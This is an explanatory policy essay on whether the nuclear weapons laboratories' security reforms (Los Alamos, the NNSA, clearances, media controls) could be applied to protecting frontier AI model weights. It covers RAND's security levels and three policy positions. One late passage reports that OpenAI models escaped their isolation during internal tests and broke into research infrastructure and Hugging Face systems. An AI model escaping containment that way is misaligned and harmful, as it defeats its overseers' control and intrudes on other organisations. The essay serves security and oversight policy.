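# Whether the security reforms of the US nuclear weapons laboratories would work at private AI developers

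## The weapons laboratories, the AI developers and what each has to protect

The United States designs its nuclear weapons at three laboratories: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. Between 1998 and 2006 the laboratories faced repeated espionage allegations and losses of classified material, most of them at Los Alamos. Congress, the Energy Department and the laboratories' managers responded with reforms. They set up a new agency to oversee the work, got rid of most of the portable disks and drives that held secrets, checked staff more closely, and in 2004 halted operations at Los Alamos until managers had dealt with its security problems.

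Frontier developers are the few private companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Like the weapons laboratories, they now hold a secret that foreign intelligence services have good reason to want. Their secret is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whether the laboratories' reforms would work at these companies depends on what each reform relied on: who owned the secret, who employed the people close to it, who paid, and who could give orders.

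### How a contractor runs a government laboratory

All three weapons laboratories are government-owned and contractor-operated. The government defines what it needs, pays for the work and owns the facilities, while a contractor runs them (National Academies, *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories*, 2013). The staff work for the contractor and are not civil servants. The Congressional Research Service (2026) traces the model to a belief that federal rules made it hard to recruit scientists, and notes that many government restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors.

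Los Alamos shows how large a weapons laboratory can be. In fiscal year 2007 it had about 13,000 employees, a campus of some 40 square miles and budget authority of about $2.7 billion, of which $1.5 billion went to nuclear weapons work. These figures come from *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (June 2008), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The University of California ran the site from the 1940s until 2006, when a consortium that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel took over. The overseeing agency writes a performance plan for the contractor each year and sets its fee according to the results, which gives the government financial as well as contractual influence over the contractor.

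The laboratories' information has a clearer owner than their workforce does. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines government information as anything that the government owns or that is produced by or for it. A warhead calculation therefore belongs to the government as soon as a contractor's physicist makes it.

Much of this material is also Restricted Data, a category defined in the Atomic Energy Act as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to generate energy, except what the government has expressly declassified. Because the definition begins from "all data", lawyers have read it to mean that such information is "born classified", or secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has stamped it and its author has no connection with the government. The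 encyclopedia entry *Restricted Data* adds that the government has had to defend in court its power to block publication on this ground only once, and that the case left the question unresolved. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, all atomic-energy information already had this status before the Act, in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, and officials gave little thought to the principles of classification until they wanted to release some of it.

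A person needs a Q clearance to see the most sensitive of this information. The Department of Energy grants it after a government background investigation. The contractor can hire whomever it likes but cannot grant the clearance. A clearance also brings duties. A Department of Energy leaflet (2010) warns new holders that they may write documents that contain Restricted Data, and that only a trained and appointed classifier can decide whether a document does.

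These rules protected a large physical inventory. By GAO's count, around the end of 2007 Los Alamos had millions of classified documents, about 60,000 classified parts, more than 4,300 pieces of classified removable media (portable items such as disks and drives) and 111 vault-type rooms. It also ran five computer networks, only one of which handled classified information. The laboratory had to account for every portable item, and its failures to do so caused most of the scandals that followed.

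### Allegations, losses and reforms, 1998 to 2006

In February 1998 President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 61, which ordered the Energy Department to fundamentally change how it handled security at the laboratories. A panel that reviewed the matter a year later judged that department officials had complied late and grudgingly.

The public controversy broke in March 1999, when Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist whom investigators suspected of passing a warhead design to China. Investigators never established that he had, and prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to a foreign power. Investigators did find that he had moved classified information from classified computers onto unmarked disks and taken the disks out of the authorised work areas. GAO's list of incidents includes this without naming him. A grand jury indicted Lee in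 December 1999 on 59 counts, and he spent nine months in jail, most of it in solitary confinement. Under a plea bargain in September 2000, he admitted one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information and prosecutors dropped the other 58. The judge released him and apologised for the way he had been detained.

In May 1999, between Lee's dismissal and his indictment, a select committee of Congress under Representative Christopher Cox released its report on Chinese espionage. According to the Arms Control Association's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999), the Cox Report found the department's security so inadequate that China had been able to acquire classified information on seven types of US warhead. The report and the Lee case led to heavier screening of laboratory staff, including polygraph tests.

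Clinton had already asked for a separate inquiry from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who advise the president on intelligence. On 18 March 1999 he asked it to describe the espionage threat to the laboratories, how that threat had changed over two decades, what the government had done about it and what more it should do. The board's chairman, the former senator Warren Rudman, formed a panel with three other members: Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency; Sidney Drell, a physicist; and Stephen Friedman, a former chairman of Goldman Sachs. Over 90 days the panel and its staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses and visited five sites. Rudman delivered the report on 13 June, and the White House made it public the next day. It was the first report the board had prepared for general release in its history of more than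 35 years.

In *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999), the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board harshly criticized the Energy Department's management. Its main conclusion was that the department could not reform itself. The board was more cautious about the spying. It thought that some very damaging compromises might have occurred, but wrote that the record in most cases supported "plausible inferences" and fell short of proof. The board proposed either a semi-autonomous agency inside the department or a wholly independent one modeled on NASA, and left the choice to the president and Congress. Congress chose the semi-autonomous agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which has overseen the weapons laboratories since it began work in 2000.

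That same year Los Alamos lost track of two hard drives that held weapon design information for the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which responds to nuclear threats. The drives turned up behind a photocopier. In November 2003 the laboratory could not account for nine items of classified removable media after a move to another building on the site. The department concluded that someone had probably destroyed them before the move. By then the department had lost patience with the University of California's management, and in 2003 it decided to open the contract to competition.

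In July 2004 Los Alamos again reported classified disks missing. Its director ordered a stand-down, suspending normal work until staff had found and fixed the problems, and parts of the laboratory stayed shut for up to ten months. The department concluded in January 2005 that the missing disks had never existed, although there were inventory labels for them. The new contractor, Los Alamos National Security, took over in June 2006.

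Four months later, in October 2006, police searching a subcontractor's home in the town of Los Alamos found a USB drive and paper documents containing classified information. The subcontractor held a clearance and had carried the material out of a highly classified building. In July 2007 the Energy Department proposed fining the University of California $3 million and its successor $300,000, and the Secretary of Energy ordered the laboratory to correct the failures behind the incident and some older ones. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (January 2008), a shorter report with the same title as the June audit, lists the amounts.

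The large reduction in portable media came in this last period. Laboratory officials told GAO that since June 2006 they had cut the number of accountable electronic items from 87,000 to 4,472 and destroyed an estimated 1.4 million old classified documents. They said they did this because of general weaknesses in the handling of classified data, so the reduction was more a response to the whole series of losses since 2000 than to the October case.

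### What a frontier developer is

A frontier developer is an ordinary company in most legal respects. Anthropic is the easiest to describe, because on 26 October 2026 it filed a registration statement with the US securities regulator to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the firm as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

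Anthropic has an unusual control structure. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as leaving the founders in charge indefinitely, since they can overrule the trust with the employees' support. Whether the trust or the founders have control, the US government appoints none of the directors and does not own the model weights.

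Other developers have different corporate structures. Google is part of a listed company. OpenAI has a nonprofit foundation, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes as a weaker constraint than Anthropic's legal duty to balance interests. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, expected OpenAI to go public in 2027.

AI developers get their money from investors and customers. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In the first half of the year, the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, nearly three times what it spent on staff.

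Most of the computing money goes to a few suppliers that also own stakes in the developers. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest investors and also its largest business counterparties, according to the research firm PitchBook (2026). In an April 2026 deal described by InterCapital, Amazon promised up to $25 billion of new investment and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Anthropic secured chips from Google and Broadcom in a second deal that month. A developer that rents its computing has to run its weights on machines in another company's buildings, whereas Los Alamos keeps its secrets on government land, behind government fences.

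The company sells use of its models. Customers send text, code or images to a model through an app or a programming interface and receive its answer. Anthropic's products include Claude Code, a tool that writes software, and the company sells both directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as the Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. Customers never receive the weights, but computers somewhere have to use them to produce every answer.

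The workforce has grown faster than any weapons laboratory has had to manage in recent decades. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), so at least four in five had been there for less than two years. Frontier developers recruit from many countries, and their staff need no government clearance unless they do classified work. The company decides what checks to make and who may have access to the weights. At the weapons laboratories, by contrast, the Rudman panel found in 1999 that some background investigations took years and that there was a backlog of tens of thousands of cases.

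### Why a copy of the weights is enough

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. It then predicts the next token by putting those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds during these steps. In training, a program adjusts the weights little by little until the predictions are good. After that, they can stay fixed. The weights contain everything the model has learned, and they can be stored as ordinary files.

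Producing those files is very expensive. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, cites estimates of $78 million in computing for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Anyone who wanted to reproduce them would also need the training data and the methods. By RAND's account, someone who steals the files needs only the model's architecture (the plan of which numbers to multiply in which order) and enough computing power to run the model. A skilled person may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

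Someone who steals a copy of a model escapes some of the developer's controls and can soon remove the others. A company can monitor how customers use its model and cut off those who abuse it, but it cannot see how a copy is used on someone else's machines. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, which builds some safeguards into the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove these safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version at scale. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irretrievably.

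A developer cannot simply lock its model weights away, because it needs to use them. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: while the model trains, while researchers experiment on it, when the company's own staff use it, when the public uses it over the internet, and when another organisation runs it on its own premises. But frontier weights take up terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is easier to notice or block than a copy of a short document would be.

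### Five levels of protection

The usual measure of how well an AI developer protects its model weights is RAND's scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5. To construct it, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords and bribery to armed break-ins. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defined each level by the class of attacker it should defeat. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

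| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals who look for an easy target and make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
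| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that lets staff use weights but not copy them, approval by more than one person, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, occasional integrity tests of employees |
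| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence |

RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as levels at which a system can "likely" thwart its attackers, but SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. SL3 is the first level to cover insiders, who were behind the Lee case and the 2006 case at Los Alamos. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a major state's best effort. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it.

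Work on SL5 has since moved on to specifications. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose contributors include security staff from frontier developers. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. Their design keeps the weights in isolated sets of machines, called weight enclaves, and allows no one to use them anywhere else. They aim to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and the ability to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

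Developers' own commitments have been more modest. Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is meant to defend against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It covers state attackers only if they use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard is close to SL3 and leaves out the kind of adversary that the Cox Report was about, although Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later.

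### The two kinds of institution side by side

The table uses Los Alamos and Anthropic as examples because they are the best-documented weapons laboratory and AI developer. The figures for Los Alamos date from the end of the reform period, and those for Anthropic date from 2026.

| | Weapons laboratory (Los Alamos) | Frontier developer (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The federal government owns the site and the information; a contractor runs the site | Shareholders own the company, and the company owns the weights; much of the computing runs on suppliers' machines |
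| Legal status of the secret | Restricted Data or other classified information, secret by law whoever produced it | A trade secret, which the company may share, sell or publish as it sees fit within general law |
| Staff | About 13,000, on the contractor's payroll; a Q clearance for the most sensitive weapons information | About 5,300, on the company's payroll; the company makes its own checks |
| Pace of hiring | Sensitive work waits for a government investigation, which in 1999 could take years | From about 940 to about 5,300 employees in 21 months |
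| Outputs | Weapons work and other research for the government, and some open science | Paid access to models, direct and through three cloud companies |
| Funding | Federal budget authority of about $2.7 billion in fiscal year 2007 | $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026; $81.3 billion from the share sale that November |
| Oversight | The NNSA, which sets the contractor's fee; Energy Department inspectors; Congress and its auditors | A board with a majority that a trust elects; founders with 50.1 percent of most shareholder votes; the securities regulator; no agency with the NNSA's powers |

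## Three views on copying the laboratories' reforms

Most people who write about the theft of model weights think frontier developers should guard the weights better, but they disagree about how much of the weapons laboratories' system to copy. Some want the state to direct frontier AI work and protect it as it protects warhead designs. Others would leave the companies in private hands and borrow particular controls, with the strictest ones for the few people and machines closest to the weights. A third, looser group thinks secrecy and state control would themselves do harm. Writers in all three groups mostly compare AI with the wartime bomb project or with nuclear materials and rarely mention the reforms of 1998 to 2006, so working out what each position implies for those reforms takes some care.

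### Put the state in charge

The best-known case for guarding AI developers like weapons laboratories is "Lock Down the Labs", an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's series Situational Awareness, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner had been a researcher at OpenAI, where he wrote an internal memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI later fired him, allegedly for leaking information.

Aschenbrenner expects that within the decade developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do the intellectual work that people do, and then superintelligence, which goes far beyond human ability. He thinks whoever has superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, so the secrets behind it will deserve at least the protection that the United States gives to bomber blueprints or nuclear secrets.

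He wants to protect model weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets, the technical ideas that let a developer train a better model or train the same one with less computing power. He compares the theft of weights to the Nazis receiving an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. In 2024 he thought algorithmic secrets were the more urgent problem, because developers were already finding the ideas that later models would depend on. He estimated that stealing them could be worth as much to China as a tenfold increase in computing power.

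He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. China could run many copies of it and catch up quickly, even from far behind. The US and China would then race, and neither would have time to make its systems safe. He thinks a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety work, while one or two months leaves none.

Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who estimated that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. Only "more or less, a government project" could bring the chance down to single digits. The state can subject employees to intense vetting, threaten leakers with prison and call on the National Security Agency. A company can do none of this, and it also has little incentive to tighten security, because a developer that slows down by 10 percent loses ground to its rivals.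 If every developer accepts the same delay, the country protects its secrets and still moves at 90 percent of full speed, which Aschenbrenner thinks is clearly better than moving at full speed and having everything stolen.

Most of the measures he lists would be familiar to a weapons designer at Los Alamos. They include isolated data centres with guards and fortifications, work inside secure rooms built for classified material, security clearances, constant monitoring, and regular attempts by government experts to break in. He would protect the machines that answer customers' requests in the same way, and restrict employees' freedom to leave.

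The argument about incentives is hard to fault, since no company gains much by slowing down alone. The argument for the state's competence is weaker. It rests on one unnamed expert's estimate and on the government's legal powers. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's security record is imperfect, and the spying successes he lists include the theft of 22 million clearance files from the US government and the infiltration of an isolated nuclear weapons programme. He also admires private trading firms that keep secrets a rival could learn in an hour's conversation. He thinks AI companies could probably defend themselves against ordinary economic espionage, which implies that they need the state only against a major power's best effort.

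Aschenbrenner's main historical example has a similar limit. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite might work in a reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German physicists made a faulty measurement of graphite, had no published result to check it against, and turned to heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner takes this as proof that secrecy can decide a race. But Fermi kept the secret at a colleague's request, before Los Alamos existed.

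In a later essay, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that "some form of government AGI project" will exist by 2027 or 2028. Buteau, in *Situational Awareness Is the AI Acceleration Thesis in One Place*, reads this as a claim that the public will not leave such a technology to start-ups, not necessarily a forecast of literal nationalisation. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts the premises about investment, AGI and military importance but disputes that a state takeover follows from them. Events up to December 2026 fit Buteau's weaker reading better. By then the US government was closely involved with frontier developers, but one of the largest had just sold shares to the public.

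Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, worked out in much more detail what a government-backed project would need. They spent a year on the question for their firm, Gladstone AI, and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and staff of frontier developers. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer, and that the United States has no real lead until it secures them. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the company left two flaws unfixed for months that together would have let someone reach and copy some of its most sensitive material. Most of their evidence likewise comes from people they do not name, and they have redacted parts of it, so readers cannot check the claim about Chinese penetration.

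Under Harris and Harris's plan, the developers would do the research in a public-private partnership rather than become government laboratories. If one department is to oversee the project, they think it will have to be the Energy Department, which already knows about supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security. But most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that the state could run such fast-moving work day to day. They would therefore limit the department to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI systems, and the chain of command. One option they mention for overseeing the project is a consortium of federally funded research and development centres, the legal category that the three weapons laboratories belong to.

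The financing would also differ from a laboratory's. By their figures, the large cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, so the government could hardly pay for the whole project. Private investors would keep funding the models and would take a share of the profits from any that the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

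The most prominent call for a state project came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It also recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and that the defence secretary give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill its orders first. Both actions send money and materials to private companies. Despite the comparison to the Manhattan Project, the recommendation contains nothing about who would own the models or how anyone would guard them. A programme on these terms could make the weights more valuable without improving their security.

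*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 30 November 2026) is more directly about protection. They argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility and "not a private business decision". If they are right, companies should no longer decide how much security is enough, but it does not follow that the government should own them. US officials already set security rules for private firms that hold classified defence contracts, and those firms remain privately owned.

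Full state control appears in the literature as a scenario to prepare for. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers what would follow if the US government took control of frontier AI development, which it places at the extreme end of a range of possible interventions. Its case that this could happen rests partly on RAND's finding that a company may be unable to stop a determined state without government assistance. But assistance is much less than control, and much of the argument for a state project moves from assistance to control without showing why assistance would fail.

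### Keep the companies private and borrow individual controls

Holders of the second position agree with Aschenbrenner that a major state can defeat frontier developers' current security, and that companies will need some help. But they disagree with him about what makes a control work. A device that limits how fast data can leave a building works whoever owns the building, and so does a rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights. A developer can therefore adopt such controls one at a time. Because most employees never need to access the weights, it can apply the most burdensome controls only to the few who do.

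The SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025, has done the most to turn this into a plan. About 100 people, including government specialists and data centre operators, take part on its technical side, and a separate group of industry security leaders gives it direction. The people it thanks include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, though it notes that being listed does not mean endorsement.

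Thiergart and colleagues describe the Task Force's purpose as keeping the option of SL5 open. They ask developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to adopt it within six months, not to operate at that level today. Putting up a shielded building or getting a chip maker to add security features takes years, so the first draft of the standard covers only the requirements that a company has to start on early, such as construction, hardware and the organisation needed to vet staff.

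Thiergart and colleagues adapt existing government rules where they can. Their controls are additions to a widely used federal catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and their building requirements draw on the intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms. But on the main points, the company takes over the government's authority. Its chief security officer or site manager accredits the rooms, and its own clearance replaces the government's, with tiers of vetting that depend on how close a person gets to the weights. They call this the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances. They leave open whether it is strong enough, and say companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers to close the gap.

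The plan also depends on an assumption about how developers will make money. SL5 is mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that, at that stage, more of a frontier model's value comes from doing research inside the company than from serving customers, so the company can afford to keep it on an isolated network. Nobody has shown this yet. Anthropic's revenue comes largely from paying customers, and a model used only inside the company brings in none of that revenue. The draft also cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be one or two years from building its own successor. If either forecast holds, some developers will need SL5 at about the time the Task Force hopes to make it possible, or sooner.

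RAND's security levels rest on the same idea of graded protection. Two years after publishing them, RAND researchers helped write *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) with co-authors mainly from security firms and research institutes. The team interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society, then held a workshop that helped refine a ranked list of priorities.

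The ranked measures would give government a large role without requiring AI companies to change owners. The measure ranked first for importance was a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, which only a government can carry out. Better sharing of information about threats and incidents ranked second, public-private partnerships sixth, security audits of AI companies seventh and a tamper-proof hardware module for holding weights eighth. The agenda also calls for public funding of measures that no single company can justify commercially, and for staff vetting adapted to AI work. Vetting did not reach the top ten for importance, although heavier screening was one of the laboratories' main responses to the Lee case.

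Three of the agenda's authors stand to gain from it because they work for Irregular, a firm that sells audits and test attacks to frontier developers. Two of them founded the firm and hold shares in it. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. The interest is a reason to be careful with the agenda's high rankings of audits and test attacks, though it does not make the recommendations wrong.

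Other writers in this camp differ over how much the government should require. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, would require little. It proposes prompt warnings from the intelligence agencies, a lead agency for the sector, and voluntary security guidelines modeled on the federal advice to biological laboratories on handling dangerous pathogens. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* reports on a forecasting exercise that found a second Manhattan Project infeasible, given the administration's view of the government's role in the economy. The article favors a partnership like the one that produced COVID-19 vaccines, with the government as a security partner.

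Like Aschenbrenner, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) openly compares AI with nuclear materials, but it draws a different lesson. Under its proposal, federal agencies, with help from the Energy Department's national laboratories, would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as Pentagon staff already do in weapons manufacturers' plants. The companies would stay private and face penalties for hiding known risks.

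At least one developer has asked for binding rules too. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI urges governments to require developers, and the firms that host and deploy their models, to secure the systems they control. It wrote this after its own models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests with reduced safeguards. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI accepts an outside requirement, but it would still control and secure its own systems.

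The table puts the main proposals in rough order, from the largest role for the state to the smallest.

| Proposal | Who does the work | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | A government-led project, though not necessarily nationalised companies | Clears staff, guards sites, tests defences, punishes leaks |
| Harris and Harris | Private developers in partnership with the government | Supervises; monitors and pays for security and control |
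| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Private developers | Sets hazard levels and required safeguards |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Private companies on long federal contracts | Provides funds and gives the project's orders priority |
| The Cipher Brief | Private developers | Shares intelligence, issues voluntary guidance, names a lead agency |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Private developers that certify their own sites | Fills gaps that companies cannot close |

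### The case against secrecy and state control

People object to the laboratory model for several reasons, though few of them are thinking of the weapons laboratories. The best-developed objection concerns foreign researchers. The Quincy Institute's March 2026 brief, *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, is about universities and the scientists they train, but its argument also applies to AI companies because they recruit from the same pool of scientists.

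The brief treats the contest between the United States and China as one between two systems for developing talent. The American system has done well because it attracts foreign students, places them in good research groups and keeps most of them. Broad restrictions damage this advantage. Some researchers go to Canada, Britain or Australia, and some return to China, which then has more reason to build up its own institutions. As contact declines, Americans also learn less about what Chinese scientists are doing, and a technological surprise becomes more likely. The Quincy Institute points to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, as a case where broad suspicion drove scientists away.

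The Quincy Institute's brief makes a serious argument against bans based on nationality, but a much weaker one against screening. It accepts that theft of intellectual property is a real problem and calls for targeted safeguards in sensitive fields, including military uses of AI. It recommends judging the risk of each project, with nationality as one factor but never the only one that decides a case, and funding institutions to do this well. Frontier model weights would fit easily into such a sensitive category, so the Quincy Institute and the SL5 Task Force could agree on a good deal.

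Advocates of tighter security generally don't want to shut foreigners out either. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advised the government both to raise security requirements for AI developers and to try to attract the best AI talent from around the world (CNAS, 2025). The Institute for Progress also asked for both secure data centres and help in recruiting "superstar" researchers (IFP, 2025). Even Harris and Harris, who regard Chinese nationals at frontier developers as a major weakness, want the government to expand a programme that helps the national laboratories hire foreigners. The dispute is about whether anyone can screen people closely without making them want to leave.

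A second group of critics worries about secrecy. Edward Teller recalled that when he and other physicists proposed in 1939 to keep fission results from the Nazis, Niels Bohr replied that secrecy must never enter physics. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes a more practical case for openness. It urges frontier developers to publish information about how far AI has automated their research, so that outside experts can study the risks and do better work on security and on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. The Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945, takes a related position in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), arguing that the public should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" when it could have verifiable evidence.

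A developer could lock up its weights and still publish test results, incident reports and descriptions of its safeguards, so neither argument is an objection to guarding weights. The problem arises if the state extends secrecy from the weights to all related information, as the law on Restricted Data does for nuclear weapons. An outside researcher who discovered a dangerous weakness in a model might then be unable to tell anyone.

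Government involvement appears to reduce what the public can see. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that officials and companies were developing safety measures in secret, while lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Two months later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described what he calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. The administration had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. In both cases the government withheld its own rules, which Congress and independent experts would need to judge whether the weights are safe.

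Secrecy is also a problem under private ownership. Harris and Harris heard repeatedly that some developers filter what they tell the government, and one former researcher told them that companies were cracking down on staff suspected of talking to officials. At the weapons laboratories, Congress's auditors could at least count the classified disks and publish the total. No public auditor has that access to a frontier developer. State oversight could therefore make some information more accessible and some less, depending on how Congress wrote the law.

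The third objection is about power, and people who favour a national project state it most clearly. Harris and Harris warn that superintelligence would concentrate power to an unprecedented degree and that existing checks and balances were not designed for it. They want something like the chain of command for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or small group could use the technology unchecked. They reply to those who most fear concentrated power that a superintelligence under Xi Jinping would be the worst case, and that an American project would at least operate under democratic oversight.

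That reply compares an American project with a Chinese dictatorship. A critic would instead compare it with the present arrangement, in which several rival companies operate under ordinary law. A single national project would clearly concentrate power more than that, and Harris and Harris consider merging the leading developers as a way to divide the profits. Power is not widely dispersed now either, given how much control Anthropic's founders keep, but customers and employees can at least leave one company for another, which they could not do with a single national project.

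*Against Aschenbrenner* argues more broadly that describing AI as a matter of national survival helps to create the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied how governments responded to threats to humanity in the twentieth century. He found that they often failed because each treated the threat as a danger to its own nation rather than to everyone, which justified extraordinary measures and a reliance on military force.

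Harris and Harris's plan for a national project gives this charge some support. They argue that defence alone cannot protect such a project, and that it would have to include operations to disrupt Chinese AI work from the first day. They acknowledge that this risks escalation, but say China would probably retaliate against a private American effort too. The laboratories' reforms, which concerned disks, clearances and managers, do not require such operations, so a company could adopt them all without attacking anyone. The charge therefore applies to a state project with its own foreign operations, and hardly at all to a company that only protects its own systems.

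### Where the views part

Much depends on how much damage a theft would do. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 would not have helped China much, and his case rests on later models that can do research. Harris and Harris write that a stolen model wipes out any lead in basic training, but add in a footnote that the country with more computing power could keep an overall advantage, because models do better when they can compute for longer before answering. The size of the lead also matters. The Cipher Brief cited estimates in 2025 that China was seven to ten months behind. A rival that close gains less from a theft than one that is years behind, unless AI begins to improve itself during those months. People who expect that will accept almost any burden for the sake of security, while those who doubt it will question whether the benefits justify the burden. Distillation, which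 copies some of a model's ability from its answers, makes the damage from a theft even harder to estimate.

The views also rest on different assumptions about the laboratories' record. Harris and Harris would give the Energy Department the leading role, partly because of its security experience, but the president's advisers concluded in 1999 that the department could not reform itself. If the agency that Congress then created did better, there is a much stronger case for a similar body to oversee AI developers. If it did not, the borrowers have the stronger case, because they can take the controls that worked without the bureaucracy.

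The Task Force's standard is not binding, so each developer decides which of its models need SL5 and when to switch it on. Washington has already shown that it can do more than advise. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. As his title suggests, Rasser wants something between inaction and a shutdown. Those who want the state in charge need it to have the power to make a company vet its staff or rebuild its data centres, which is different from the power to switch off a product.

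Finally, the sides disagree about what is feasible, though some that disagree on other questions agree here. Harris and Harris want intense vetting but consider the government's clearance process too slow and too poorly informed to use. Like the Task Force, they would rely on private background checks. They also report that several teams studying whether an existing data centre could be brought up to the necessary standard had tentatively concluded that it could not, which supports the Task Force's insistence on building early.

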